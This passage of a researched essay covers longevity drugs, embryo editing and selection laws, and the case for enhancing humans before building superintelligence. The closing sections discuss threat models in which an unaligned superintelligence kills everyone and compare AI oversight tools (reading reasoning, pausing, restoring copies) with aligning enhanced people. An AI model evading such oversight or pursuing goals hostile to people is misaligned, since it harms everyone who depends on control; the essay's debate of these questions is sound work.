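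*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* gives more reason for hope. In the 1960s, people also thought progress was nearly over, but then deaths from heart disease fell sharply. Life expectancy is still rising in northern Italy, Switzerland and parts of Spain. The two papers do not really conflict, since the forecasts extend existing trends, which a treatment for ageing would break.

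### Rapamycin in animals

Doctors use rapamycin to stop transplant patients from rejecting their new organs. It blocks mTOR, a protein that makes cells grow when food is plentiful. In 2009 American researchers found that mice lived longer on the drug even if they started it at 20 months, roughly equivalent to age 60 in people. *Bench to bedside* (Lamming, 2026) reports that at least twelve other groups have since studied its effect on mouse lifespan, and calls it the most reproducible drug of its kind.

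| Treatment | Animals | Change in lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| Rapamycin from 20 months | Genetically varied mice | 9% in males, 13% in females |
| Three times that dose, from 9 months | Genetically varied mice | 23% in males, 26% in females |
| Rapamycin and the cancer drug trametinib, from 6 months | One type of crossbred mouse | 27% in males, 35% in females |
| Removal of senescent cells | Genetically engineered mice | About 25% |
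| Rapamycin from middle age | 66 marmosets, including untreated controls | 15%, preliminary |

These percentages are hard to translate to people. If people responded in proportion to the mice that started rapamycin at 20 months, they would gain about 7 to 11 years. But de Grey pointed out that eating less, which affects some of the same biology, adds about six months to a year in every species studied, whether short-lived or long-lived. If rapamycin worked the same way, people would hardly notice the gain. The marmosets don't settle the question, because they usually live only about a decade, so a 15% gain is also roughly a year.

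Rapamycin may also slow overall ageing less than the table suggests. One extensive study of male mice concluded that the drug mainly delayed cancer and left the rate of ageing unchanged. Cancer kills most laboratory mice but only about one person in six, so delaying it may extend human lives less. Laboratory mice are also protected from many germs, so studies of them could understate the risks of a drug that weakens the immune system. A trial in pet dogs, which live in ordinary homes, had enrolled 158 dogs by 2025 but has no results yet.

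### Drugs for ageing in people

*Influence of rapamycin on safety and healthspan metrics after one year* (Moel, Harinath and colleagues, 2025) reports what was then the longest trial of rapamycin for healthy ageing. The researchers gave healthy adults 5 mg or 10 mg of the drug a week, or a placebo, for 48 weeks, and 114 of 125 participants finished. The drug did not change the amount of fat around the organs, which was the trial's main outcome. Women on the higher dose ended with about 6% more lean tissue, relative to where they began, than women on the placebo. However, that group had only eight women, and the researchers made many comparisons, so the result could easily be due to chance. The pharmacy-made capsules also delivered only about a third as much drug as standard tablets, so we can learn little from the trial about full doses.

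Results for the immune system are more encouraging. Joan Mannick and colleagues gave people aged 65 and over a close relative of rapamycin for six weeks, and they responded better to a flu vaccine afterwards. But in a later trial of another mTOR drug, older people had fewer laboratory-confirmed infections but not fewer respiratory illnesses with symptoms. In October 2026, University of Missouri researchers reported that rapamycin increased blood flow to the brain in healthy middle-aged people at higher genetic risk of Alzheimer's disease (Williams 2026, *Anti-aging drug boosts brain blood flow in people at higher Alzheimer's risk*). It is too early to know whether fewer of them will develop the disease.

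Many people are taking rapamycin in the hope of ageing more slowly, without waiting for better evidence. Lamming cites an estimate of at least 18,000. The drug can raise blood sugar and blood fats, and a New York doctor who prescribed it to about 1,500 patients thought it roughly doubled their risk of bacterial infection. The entrepreneur Bryan Johnson, known for his efforts not to age, stopped taking it because of side effects.

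No trial has shown that a drug meant to slow ageing lengthens human life, and a trial that could show this would have to be very large or very long. If researchers gave a drug to 1,500 people aged 70 and a placebo to another 1,500, about 175 people on the placebo would die within five years. If the drug cut deaths by a tenth, about 158 people on the drug would die, and chance alone could easily produce that difference. For this reason, the American researchers who want to test the diabetes drug metformin on 3,000 older people plan to count new diseases as well as deaths. They have struggled for years to pay for the trial.

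Drugs for particular diseases already help some people live longer. In a 2023 trial of 17,604 overweight people with heart disease, 4.3% of those taking the weight-loss drug semaglutide died, compared with 5.2% of those on a placebo. A drug can therefore save lives even if no one knows whether it affects ageing.

### Making old cells younger

In 2006 the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka used four genes to turn adult mouse cells back into something like embryonic cells. A person whose nerve cells all changed this way would die, so other researchers try partial reprogramming, which is meant to make a cell work like a young one without changing its type. In 2020 Sinclair's laboratory at Harvard used three of the four genes to restore some vision in old mice and in mice with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve.

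Results from such experiments can sound larger than they are. In 2024 researchers at the company Rejuvenate Bio reported that the three genes extended the remaining life of very old mice by 109%. The treated mice lived another 18.5 weeks instead of about 9, which made their whole lives only about 7% longer.

Life Biosciences (2026), a Boston company that Sinclair co-founded, announced in June that it had treated the first person in a trial of partial reprogramming. Doctors inject a virus carrying the three genes into one eye, and the genes are active only while the patient takes an antibiotic. The trial may include up to 18 people, 12 with glaucoma and 6 with another disease of the optic nerve.

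In October the company reported that the treatment appeared safe in the first three patients and that two of them had early signs of better vision (Park, 2026, *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*). All three had glaucoma and received the lowest dose, and the results came from day 56 (DeepTech, 2026, *“返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善*). The results are encouraging, but scores on visual field tests vary from one visit to the next, and nobody knows whether the improvement will last.

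The main worry is that reprogramming could turn some cells cancerous. In Scientific American's *World-first*, the longevity researcher Matt Kaeberlein said "the potential for catastrophic side effects is high", and that the eye was a good place to start because mistakes there are less likely to kill. The company's chief scientist said it was not trying to rejuvenate the whole body at this point, so even complete success in the eye would not yet provide a treatment for ageing, only one for blindness.

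### What AI has contributed

The best result in patients comes from rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose which protein to block and to design a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to go from choosing the protein to having a drug candidate ready for further testing.

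Insilico then tested the drug on 71 patients in China, who took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks (*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*). Patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 ml more air in one breath than at the start, while those on the placebo lost 20 ml (*The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*). Each group had fewer than 20 people, so the result needs to be confirmed in a larger trial.

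The protein Insilico chose to target is also involved in ageing, so researchers measured 2,841 proteins in the blood of 42 participants and applied six "ageing clocks". These are formulas that estimate a person's biological age from such measurements. All six broadly suggested that patients on the drug had become biologically younger. But Garth (2026), in *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test*, notes that their blood may have looked younger only because their lungs were improving. A test in healthy people would help settle this, but nobody knows whether lowering a clock's estimate makes a person live longer.

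AI has done more in laboratories. In 2025 OpenAI and Retro Biosciences used a specialized model to redesign two of Yamanaka's proteins, and cells that received the new versions produced more than 50 times as much of certain markers of reprogramming. AI has also found promising antibiotics and cancer drugs. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* warns against reading too much into such work. In one famous case, AI-designed molecules worked in cells, but critics noted that the designers relied heavily on existing knowledge of the target and that their advertised timeline left out the time spent developing the model.

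AI can shorten the search for a drug, but patients still take time to respond to it, and trials of ageing take the longest. So far AI has produced a promising lung drug and useful laboratory tools, but no treatment that has lengthened anyone's life by slowing ageing.

### Physical strength

Healthy people can already make themselves much stronger with drugs. In 1996 Shalender Bhasin and colleagues gave healthy men large weekly doses of testosterone for ten weeks. Men who took testosterone without training gained about 3 kg of lean mass, more than the 2 kg gained by men who lifted weights without the drug. Men who took testosterone and lifted weights gained 6 kg.

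Long-term steroid use can damage the heart and reduce fertility. A Danish study published in 2024 found that 1,189 men caught using steroids were 2.8 times as likely to die over about 11 years as other men of the same age. Some of that difference may come from other risks these men took.

Drugs and gene therapies that block myostatin, a protein that limits muscle growth, might avoid some of these problems. Mice without the gene for myostatin have muscles two to three times the normal size. But in a trial of 180 older people with weak muscles, a drug that blocks the myostatin pathway added muscle without improving performance on physical tests more than a placebo did. No placebo-controlled trial has shown that gene therapy makes healthy people stronger.

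A drug taken to extend life might reduce strength. In a trial of 40 inactive adults, those who took rapamycin during a 13-week exercise programme could stand up from a chair fewer times afterwards than those who took a placebo. Someone who takes rapamycin to stay healthy in old age may therefore lose some of the benefit of exercise, which has far better evidence behind it.

### How much longer people can expect to live

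The table below gives rough estimates for people in a rich country, assuming that the risk of death doubles with every eight years of age. The third column also assumes that death rates at each age keep falling by 1 to 1.5% a year, near the recent pace in many rich countries. The last column shows how much a drug that halved the risk of death would add on average if it became available in 2046 and death rates otherwise stayed the same. Such a drug would be much better than any that exists today.

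| Age now | Years left at today's death rates | Gain from ordinary progress | Gain from the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 51 | 5 to 8 years | 7 years |
| 50 | 32 | 3 to 4 years | 5 years |
| 70 | 16 | 1 to 2 years | 1 year |

The 70-year-old gains little from the drug mainly because he or she has only about a one in three chance of living to 2046 to take it. If the chance of having such a drug by then is one in four, which is only a guess, a 30-year-old can expect to gain about 7 to 10 years in total from research that does not depend on advanced AI. A 50-year-old can expect to gain about 4 to 6 years, and a 70-year-old 1 or 2. By comparison, a long study of British doctors found that smokers who quit at 30 gained about 10 years and those who quit at 50 gained about 6.

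On the same assumptions, a woman of 60 has about 24 years left and can expect research to add about three. These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Life expectancy in the United States hardly rose during the 2010s, and if progress stalled like that everywhere, even the 30-year-old might gain almost nothing. If de Grey is right about escape velocity but his predicted date is a few decades too early, the 30-year-old could gain centuries, while most people now aged 70 would die too soon to benefit.

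## 2015 to 2026: who restricts enhancement, and why

Governments restrict some kinds of enhancement. In the United States, Britain, the European Union and China, nobody can lawfully start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Choosing an embryo for its likely intelligence is legal in the United States, but British clinics are not allowed to do it. Healthy adults who want to try an anti-ageing drug can often find a doctor to prescribe one.

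### The gene-edited twins

In 2018, He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twin girls whose father had HIV. Clinics could already prevent infection by washing sperm, so the girls did not need the edit. The consent form described the project as AIDS vaccine development. A third edited child was born in 2019, and that December a Shenzhen court convicted He Jiankui and two collaborators of practising medicine illegally. The three had forged ethics documents. He Jiankui received three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, according to USC's *Build-A-Baby*.

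In a video released with the announcement, He Jiankui said that loving parents do not try to raise a child's IQ and that the practice should be banned. Some people suspected that he had enhanced the girls anyway, because mice without the gene he targeted learn better, but there is no evidence that he made them cleverer. Stein (2025) reports that he has become defiant since leaving prison and vows to go back to editing babies.

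### Laws on editing embryos

China forbade clinics to alter embryos for reproduction in 2003, but breaking that rule was not itself a crime, so prosecutors had to use the law on illegal medical practice. Since March 2021, the criminal code has punished anyone who implants an edited embryo in serious circumstances, with up to seven years in prison in the worst cases.

The American restriction is a condition on the budget of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA treats an edited embryo as a biological product, so a clinic needs its permission for a trial. Since December 2015, Congress has barred the agency from considering such trials. The rule is currently in section 734 of *H. R. 5371*, a spending bill that became *Public Law 119-37* (2025). It forbids the FDA to acknowledge an application that involves a heritable change to an embryo, and any such application counts as never received.

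The rule is part of a yearly budget, so it lapses unless Congress renews it. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped it, but the full committee restored it within weeks. Congress voted in September 2026 to extend existing funding to 11 December (Marcia Smith, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, 2026), and such extensions normally keep the old conditions. The House's bill for 2027 also includes the rule, according to FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1*. Michigan Public reported in 2025 that some observers say the ban could change because the Trump administration favors deregulation and supports reproductive technologies such as IVF.

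Section 734 contains no rationale. In April 2015 Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, said the agency would not fund embryo editing because the safety risks were serious and impossible to quantify, the next generation could not consent, and there was no compelling medical use.

British law lets a clinic place only a "permitted embryo" in a woman, and *Activities governed by the Act*, part of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, excludes any embryo whose DNA has been altered. Parliament allowed one exception, for preventing serious mitochondrial disease. Doctors in Newcastle replace a mother's faulty mitochondria with a donor's, and in July 2025 they reported eight babies born this way. The American rule blocks this treatment as well as enhancement, so it denies some families a way to prevent disease.

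The European Union's 2014 clinical trials regulation forbids gene therapy trials that change a person's germline. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also prohibits eugenic practices, especially those that aim to select people. Some member states go further, and in Germany altering the DNA of a human germ cell can bring up to five years in prison. When Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies in 2020, they found 75 countries that prohibited making babies from edited embryos, a few of them with exceptions, and none that expressly allowed it.

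### Laws on choosing embryos

No US federal law limits which traits parents may select for. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that polygenic embryo screening should not yet be used outside research, but clinics don't have to follow that advice.

Britain's fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), enforces a much stricter rule. The law lists the purposes for which a clinic may test an embryo and bans testing for any other. The HFEA's chief executive, Peter Thompson, explains in *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK, is not supported by evidence* that a clinic may test for a serious condition only if there is a particular risk of it, usually because it runs in the family. Polygenic scores don't meet this requirement, even for disease. British clinics also may not use scores obtained abroad to choose an embryo.

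That part of the rule is hard to enforce. The American company Herasight has worked with couples at British clinics, Femtech World reports, and clinics routinely ask patients which embryo they prefer. A patient who doesn't give a reason will probably get her choice. Cristina Hickman, who founded a London clinic, doubts that a judge would make a woman accept one embryo if she wanted another (BioNews' *UK couples sending embryo data to USA for PGT-P*).

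BioNews' *Why I think PGT-P should be legalised in the UK* argues that the law makes patients less safe, because they can legally obtain their embryos' scores but their own doctors are not allowed to explain them. Thompson disputes part of this, saying that data protection law gives patients no right to embryo data that cannot lawfully guide their treatment. But once a couple have the scores, a doctor who is not allowed to discuss them can hardly correct a company's exaggerations.

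Thompson also argues that screening could lower a couple's chance of having a baby, because they may reject healthy embryos over a small risk of disease. This is a good reason not to discard embryos but a weaker objection to ranking them, since a couple can still use the second embryo if the first fails. He accepts that Parliament, which last looked at the law in 2008, may want to do so again. There is no sign that this will happen soon. Minutes in HFEA's *Authority meeting* (2026) record the chair's disappointment that the government left the regulator's proposed reforms out of its plans for the year.

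| Place | Pregnancy with an edited embryo | Choosing an embryo by predicted IQ |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No lawful route while Congress renews the budget rule | Legal |
| United Kingdom | Illegal, except for mitochondrial donation | Illegal for clinics |
| European Union | EU law forbids trials | Members decide; Germany and France allow testing only on medical grounds |
| China | A crime | Outside the permitted uses, which concern genetic disease |

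### The call for a ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 three organizations that represent scientists and companies working on gene and cell therapy called for a worldwide ten-year moratorium on making babies from edited embryos. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) says that nobody can yet ensure the procedure is safe, that it meets no compelling medical need, and that the world lacks the rules and ethical agreement it would require. It also mentions eugenics. The organizations want stronger legal bans and want to deny money, academic credit and equipment to anyone who goes ahead. Their statement has no legal force, as BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes.

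The safety argument is strong for now. In June 2026 Columbia University researchers reported editing early embryos with far less chromosome damage than older methods, but their leader said the technique was not ready for use in reproduction (D'Agostino). ISCT, one of the three organizations, reproduces a headline saying that the method "fixes some mutations and creates others".

The argument from medical need would rule out enhancement even if it were perfectly safe, because enhancement by definition goes beyond medical need. Smith and Hunt (2026) repeat this argument in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* as the first of their three reasons for waiting at least ten years. The organizations also have a stated interest of their own, since they fear that a premature attempt would damage trust in the gene therapies their members develop for patients.

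If the moratorium held and someone made an edited baby as soon as it ended in 2035, that child would turn 25 in about 2061.

### Drugs for people who are not ill

Regulators sometimes approve drugs for purposes other than treating or preventing disease, though advocates of life extension often complain that they don't, and that ageing does not count as a disease. American law defines a drug as something meant to treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or any function of the body, and European law has a similar definition. The FDA has approved contraceptives, Botox for frown lines and a treatment for hair loss. In 2003 it approved growth hormone for very short children with no known illness.

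A company that wants to sell an enhancement still faces obstacles. Regulators weigh benefits against risks, and they accept less risk for a healthy person than for a dying one. Insurers seldom cover anything except illness. Some restrictions target enhancement directly. Steroids and stimulants such as Ritalin are controlled drugs, and distributing growth hormone in the United States is a federal crime unless it is for a medical use the government has approved. A doctor who sells it to healthy people as a treatment for ageing risks up to five years in prison.

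The FDA has never approved a drug for ageing itself. The World Health Organization planned to include "old age" in its latest classification of diseases, but dropped the term after critics said it would encourage prejudice against older people. Classifying ageing as a disease may matter less than it seems. In 2015 the scientists planning the metformin trial met FDA officials, who were open to a trial that counted several age-related diseases together. The agency's veterinary branch has gone further and accepted evidence that a drug can reasonably be expected to lengthen the lives of large dogs.

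Lack of funding is a bigger obstacle to the metformin trial than the lack of official recognition of ageing as a disease. The trial would cost tens of millions of dollars, and no company could earn that back because metformin is a cheap generic drug. Official recognition would help with a new patented drug, because insurers would be more likely to cover it.

The 60-year-old woman can legally take rapamycin if a doctor agrees to prescribe it, as thousands of people already do. She may soon have more options in Montana, where a 2025 law lets licensed clinics offer drugs that have completed only the first stage of human testing. In either case, she would be taking a drug without knowing whether it works.

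### What companies sell, and for how much

| Company | Service | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Orchid | Genetic screening of embryos, mainly for disease | $2,500 per embryo |
| Nucleus | Scores for disease and traits, including IQ | $10,000 for up to 20 embryos, or about $40,000 with IVF |
| Herasight | Scores for disease and traits, including IQ | $15,000 for a few embryos, $50,000 for about a hundred |

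These prices come from D'Agostino and from Socialter's *Génétique* (2026). Genomic Prediction, the first company in the business, stopped predicting IQ after a controversy and now screens only for disease.

A couple who already have five embryos and pay Nucleus $10,000 can expect a gain of about 3.6 IQ points after allowing for failed transfers, or about $2,800 a point. If they went through IVF only for the test and paid $40,000, the cost would be about $11,000 a point. American state schools spend roughly $16,500 per pupil each year, so if a year of school adds 1 to 5 points, each point costs about $3,300 to $16,500, though school also has other benefits, such as teaching children to read. The cost per point of embryo selection is therefore similar to that of school, but parents pay for selection themselves, and the price excludes most families as effectively as a ban would.

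Nobody is selling edited embryos yet. Undark (2026) lists three American startups that had considered it. Manhattan Genomics closed in March after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics, which aims to repair genes that cause disease (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies*). Preventive has looked at places with looser rules, including the United Arab Emirates, USC reports. Its founder says that it aims to prevent severe disease and is still doing preclinical research. Only Bootstrap Bio is reportedly interested in raising intelligence, according to a news article reposted by Cybertechmag (2025), which adds that none of the three had many staff or laboratories.

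### Objections and replies

Disability advocates began criticizing prenatal tests long before anyone sold polygenic scores. The bioethicist Adrienne Asch, who was blind, argued that parents who reject a fetus because of a disability judge the whole child by one trait. She supported abortion rights and criticized the reasons for testing more than its legality. Her argument applies less well to a couple who choose between two embryos with slightly different IQ scores, since neither choice implies that some kind of person would be better off not existing. A more practical worry is that voters may be less willing to pay for disability support if disability becomes rarer and looks like the parents' fault. That danger is real, but governments could address it by protecting funding for that support.

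Geneticists mostly object that companies promise too much. Julie Steffann of Université Paris Cité told Socialter that the companies add up the effects of variants, although nothing guarantees that these effects are independent. She also said that intelligence is not genetically determined. Her first point raises a fair question, but tests on siblings have partly answered it, because the sums predict some of the difference between them. Her second is true but doesn't count against selection, which only requires genes to have some influence. BioNews' *PGT-P in the UK* replies to the regulators that the scores have improved a lot since anyone last considered the law, and that good counselling can keep patients from being misled.

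Stanford law professor Hank Greely criticizes editing startups more harshly. He told NPR (2025) that Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast and breaking things is especially dangerous in reproduction because "the things you are breaking are babies".

The Catholic Church objects to IVF itself. Its 2008 instruction *Dignitas Personae* also rejects germline therapy in its present state because of the risks to the child, and warns that genetic engineering for non-medical purposes would promote a eugenic mentality. The Southern Baptist Convention's public policy arm (ERLC 2025) complains that the American fertility industry is almost unregulated, and opposes any further taxpayer funding for it. Writing for a pro-life group, Pelliccioni (2026) argues in *Against Designer-ish Babies* that embryo selection is wrong because it kills the embryos parents do not want.

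Anyone who believes that an embryo has a right to life has good reason to oppose discarding one. But couples in IVF often have embryos left over no matter how they choose which to implant, so ranking five embryos doesn't necessarily increase the number that die. It would if couples made extra embryos to have more to choose from, which the companies' larger packages encourage.

Pelliccioni also raises the history of eugenics. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927) the US Supreme Court allowed states to sterilize people by force, and officials sterilized more than 60,000 Americans between 1900 and 1970, often citing low intelligence. The Economist, which she was answering, had argued that murderous coercion is very different from parents wanting information. Force was indeed the main wrong of the old programmes, but the history is still a reason to be wary of official rankings of people and of any pressure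 on parents to use them. Fechtel describes a milder pressure in Nucleus's 2025 advertisements in New York, which used slogans such as "Have a smarter baby", and thinks parents may come to feel irresponsible if they don't screen.

Her other complaint is that the scores work best for people of European ancestry, so those families would benefit most. Collecting genetic data from more people of other ancestries would fix this better than a ban, but the unfairness will remain until someone does it.

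### What the public thinks

People are much more willing to prevent disease than to enhance, and their answers depend heavily on the question.

- **Brain implants.** In November 2021 the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults about the widespread use of brain chips that let people process information far faster and more accurately. Only 13% called it a good idea for society, and 56% called it a bad one.
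- **Gene editing.** The same survey asked about editing that would greatly reduce a baby's risk of serious disease. Opinion was evenly split, with 30% on each side and the rest unsure, but about half would want it for their own baby.
- **Embryo selection.** A 2023 study by Michelle Meyer and colleagues asked 6,823 Americans how likely they were to use various methods to raise a child's chance of entering a top-100 college from 3% to 5%. For polygenic selection, 38% were more likely than not to use it. The figure was 28% for gene editing and 68% for a course to prepare for the entrance test.
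- **Selection for different purposes.** In a survey of about 1,400 Americans published in 2024, roughly three quarters approved of screening embryos for the risk of physical illness, but only about a third approved of screening for traits unrelated to disease.

In Britain, a 2022 Ipsos survey of 2,233 people found that 53% supported gene editing to prevent a severe condition such as cystic fibrosis, and 20% supported letting parents use it to choose features such as height or eye colour. Public opinion helps explain why the laws make exceptions for disease, but it does not justify the laws by itself, because most people's dislike of a brain chip is not a reason to forbid it to someone who wants one.

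### Is anyone withholding enhancement until superintelligence arrives?

None of these laws, official statements or calls for a moratorium cites the arrival of advanced AI as a reason to wait. They cite concerns about safety, the consent of future people, fairness and eugenics, as well as the lack of a medical need. Most of the laws were also written before politicians took any serious interest in superintelligence. China's rules date from 2003, Britain last revised its rules on embryo testing in 2008, and Congress first passed the American budget rule in 2015.

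AI developers are not all asking people to wait. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and is among the people trying hardest to build superintelligence, is also paying for enhancement. He has backed Preventive, according to Gizmodo, and was an early investor in Genomic Prediction. He has put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing.

Society is therefore not using the law to withhold enhancement until superintelligence arrives. Some donors may be waiting for it, funding AI safety instead of research on ageing because they expect a superintelligence to do that research better. Their choice is not a ban, but it can lead to deaths if superintelligence arrives later than they expect.

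Arguing about AI timelines will not help people who want the bans lifted. They need to show that editing is safe enough for the first children, or that clinics can sell scores without misleading parents. Supporters of putting AI first cannot cite these laws as evidence for their view either, and the laws may cause them a problem later. If a superintelligence worked out how to edit embryos safely, that would answer the main objection, but British clinics still could not legally use its method, and the FDA would still have to treat an application to test it as never received.

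## 2011 to 2026: the return of the case for smarter humans first

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that he might switch jobs if enhancing people proved easier and safer than building a Friendly AI. By 2023 he was recommending enhancement as humanity's way out of the danger from AI, although the methods for making people smarter had hardly improved since 2008. He had come to think that AI was far harder to make safe than he had hoped, and that governments might be able to stop its development for a time. Others had argued more than a decade earlier that enhancement should come first.

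### Clever enough to build it but not to make it safe

In 2011 the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that people of present intelligence would probably fail to build a Friendly AI, even with unlimited money, and might well build an unfriendly one by accident. People seem to be, at best, barely clever enough to build a superintelligence of any kind. A friendly one has to meet an extra requirement, so building it takes at least as much intelligence, and probably more. There is therefore probably a range of intelligence in which people can build a superintelligence but can't make it safe, and Dai feared that humanity was in that range.

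He preferred creating more people as gifted as the mathematician John von Neumann, by cloning or embryo selection, and trying to delay AI until they grew up. If that went wrong, he thought, human values would probably still have some influence on the future. He also guessed that the risk of building an unfriendly AI by accident first rises with the builders' intelligence and then falls. If he was right and humanity is still at the stage where the risk rises, a small gain in intelligence would increase the risk, and only a large gain would reduce it.

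Luke Muehlhauser was less convinced. In 2013 he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. He thought that people with IQs of 130 to 170 could work out how to build a Friendly AI in 50 to 150 years, if they studied the right problems and did not have to race anyone. If they failed, he expected it to be for lack of rationality and philosophical skill, and he was not confident that either improves with IQ above about 140. He also expected enhancement to spread widely and speed up economic growth, and he leaned, unhappily, towards thinking that slower growth gives AI safety a better chance.

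Much of this disagreement is about how long people can put off AI. If they could prevent a race to build it for 150 years, they might not need enhanced researchers, but they would have more reason to want them if they could prevent it for only 50.

### Why Yudkowsky changed his mind

In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in Time magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs. He proposed using the halt to augment human intelligence. His list of possible methods that year included linking the brains of 64 people, an untested idea he had suggested to the Extropians in 2001. Its continued presence on the list shows how slowly the field had moved.

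In 2008 he had hoped a small group would design an AI it understood. Companies have instead built AI that nobody fully understands, so he now thinks a safe superintelligence is far out of reach. He had also dismissed a halt to AI development as impractical, but he now thinks it is necessary anyway because every other course ends in disaster. Neither change came from new evidence about enhancement, so his old reasons for expecting it to be slow still apply.

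*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, in the book's online supplement, compares today's AI researchers to alchemists, who sincerely believed they were learning to turn lead into gold. Knowing how to do something ought to feel different from only thinking you know, but the alchemists could not tell the difference. Scientists usually discover such mistakes when their experiments fail. If the first serious failure with a superintelligence kills everyone, researchers have to know beforehand whether their plan will work.

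A few people have managed something like this. Einstein worked out general relativity from slight early evidence, long before anyone could put a clock on a satellite and measure its drift. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann would notice themselves rationalizing and correct for it, and might reach the point where "whenever they expect to succeed, they do succeed".

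Many AI researchers would rather have AI solve the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve a problem that the best human researchers can't would be smart enough to be dangerous, and that those researchers could not check its answer. Enhanced humans would at least start with ordinary human motives.

Their explanation of why trial and error may fail is convincing if the first serious mistake is final. The claim that greater intelligence would bring the necessary self-knowledge has much less support. Einstein spent about three decades on a unified theory of physics that never worked. Muehlhauser had cited the psychologist Keith Stanovich's research, which shows that clever people are often irrational. People far cleverer than Einstein might judge their own ideas better than he did, but there are no known examples of such people.

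### Aiming for one person in a trillion

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen worked on AI safety before turning to human enhancement, and he regrets not switching sooner. His 2024 survey, *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, aims for many people with mental ability seven standard deviations above average, which would be an IQ of 205. On a bell curve, about one person in a trillion reaches that level. Only about 100 billion people have ever lived, so probably nobody has. He aims so high because he thinks the philosophical problems behind safe AI are beyond everyone now alive. He stops at seven because more drastic changes to human development would add unnecessary risk.

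The survey covers methods for embryos and for adults:

| Method | Benson-Tilsen's view | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Germline engineering | Will work, and could add 50 IQ points or more | Nobody can reliably reset the chemical marks that control which genes an embryo uses |
| Editing genes in adult brains | At best 2 to 3 standard deviations | Getting the edits into enough cells, many years after the brain has developed |
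| Linking distant brain areas, or two people's brains | Might help | Implants make fewer than 10,000 connections; linking brain areas probably takes over a million |
| Transplanting laboratory-grown neurons | Might help | Risky surgery, and nobody can grow good enough neurons |
| Chemical signals that restore childlike learning | Unclear | Unknown harm, and adults may have lost the necessary connections for good |
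| Running a scanned brain on a computer | Could work, but very dangerous | A partial success could produce a dangerous AI |

His figure of 50 points is based on a polygenic score that explains about 12% of the differences in IQ. He estimates that each standard deviation of selection on that score raises IQ by about a third of a standard deviation, so ten would add about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. Gaining all seven standard deviations of IQ with the same score would take about 21 standard deviations of selection. Even with a score that explains 19%, as Nucleus says its newest one does, it would take about 16, far outside the range in which anyone has tested such scores.

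In November 2025, Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 1* (short for human intelligence amplification and existential risk) explained why he expects smarter people to make AI less dangerous. He believes this partly because Yudkowsky does, so his agreement is not fully independent evidence, but he also gives his own arguments.

In one argument, Benson-Tilsen applies Bostrom and Ord's reversal test. Benson-Tilsen says that making people less intelligent would not reduce the danger from AI, and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best one, so more would probably help. But less intelligence might well reduce this danger, since people who could not build a superintelligence would not be at risk from one. If Dai's rising and falling curve is right, the test does not support small gains in intelligence, though large ones could still help.

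Benson-Tilsen's better argument is that good results take more understanding than bad ones. Anybody can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Making nuclear material melt down is also much easier than drawing useful power from it. Careless AI builders can fail many times before they make something dangerous, whereas anyone trying to make a superintelligence safe may get only one attempt. Greater intelligence should therefore help safety more than it helps destruction.

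Persson and Savulescu also started from the idea that harming is easier than helping, but they concluded that smarter people would be more dangerous. Which conclusion is right depends on what people can already do. More intelligence may enable people to cause a disaster that is just beyond their present ability, but it mostly helps prevent one they can already cause. An AI disaster seems increasingly to be of the second kind, which favours Benson-Tilsen's conclusion, provided that the smarter people arrive in time.

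### Would enhanced people share other people's values?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks it would be harder to make enhanced humans safe than to make AI safe. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) imagines a society that creates huge numbers of enhanced people, perhaps with IQs in the 300s. If each child cost $100,000 and society spent $1 trillion a year, roughly what is spent on AI data centres, it could produce ten million a year, about as many as are born in China. Everyone else would soon depend on these people's decisions, much as humanity might come to depend on AI.

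Millidge points out that people naturally want power and status, that power tends to corrupt them, and that clever sociopaths hide their intentions well. Engineers can read much of an AI's reasoning, choose what it learns from, pause it, restore an earlier version and run experiments on copies, none of which anyone can do to a person. Geneticists who wanted to select for kindness would have to learn how genes shape character, with hardly any data on extreme cases, and wait about 20 years to see each result. Engineers can also make many copies of one safe AI, but every enhanced person would be different. If neuroscientists learned enough about the brain to check people's motives reliably, they might also know enough to build a brain-like AI.

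A reply from 2026, *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, argues that similar beings tend to have similar values. An enhanced child would have a human brain, grow up in a family and join existing institutions, while an AI is a new kind of mind. Parents and teachers also know a great deal about raising children. Enhancement would proceed slowly enough for governments to respond, and the size of the human skull would limit how far it went. One commenter adds that a society could cope if one enhanced person in a hundred were a psychopath, because the other 99 could keep that person in check, whereas a single careless AI project might ruin things for everyone.

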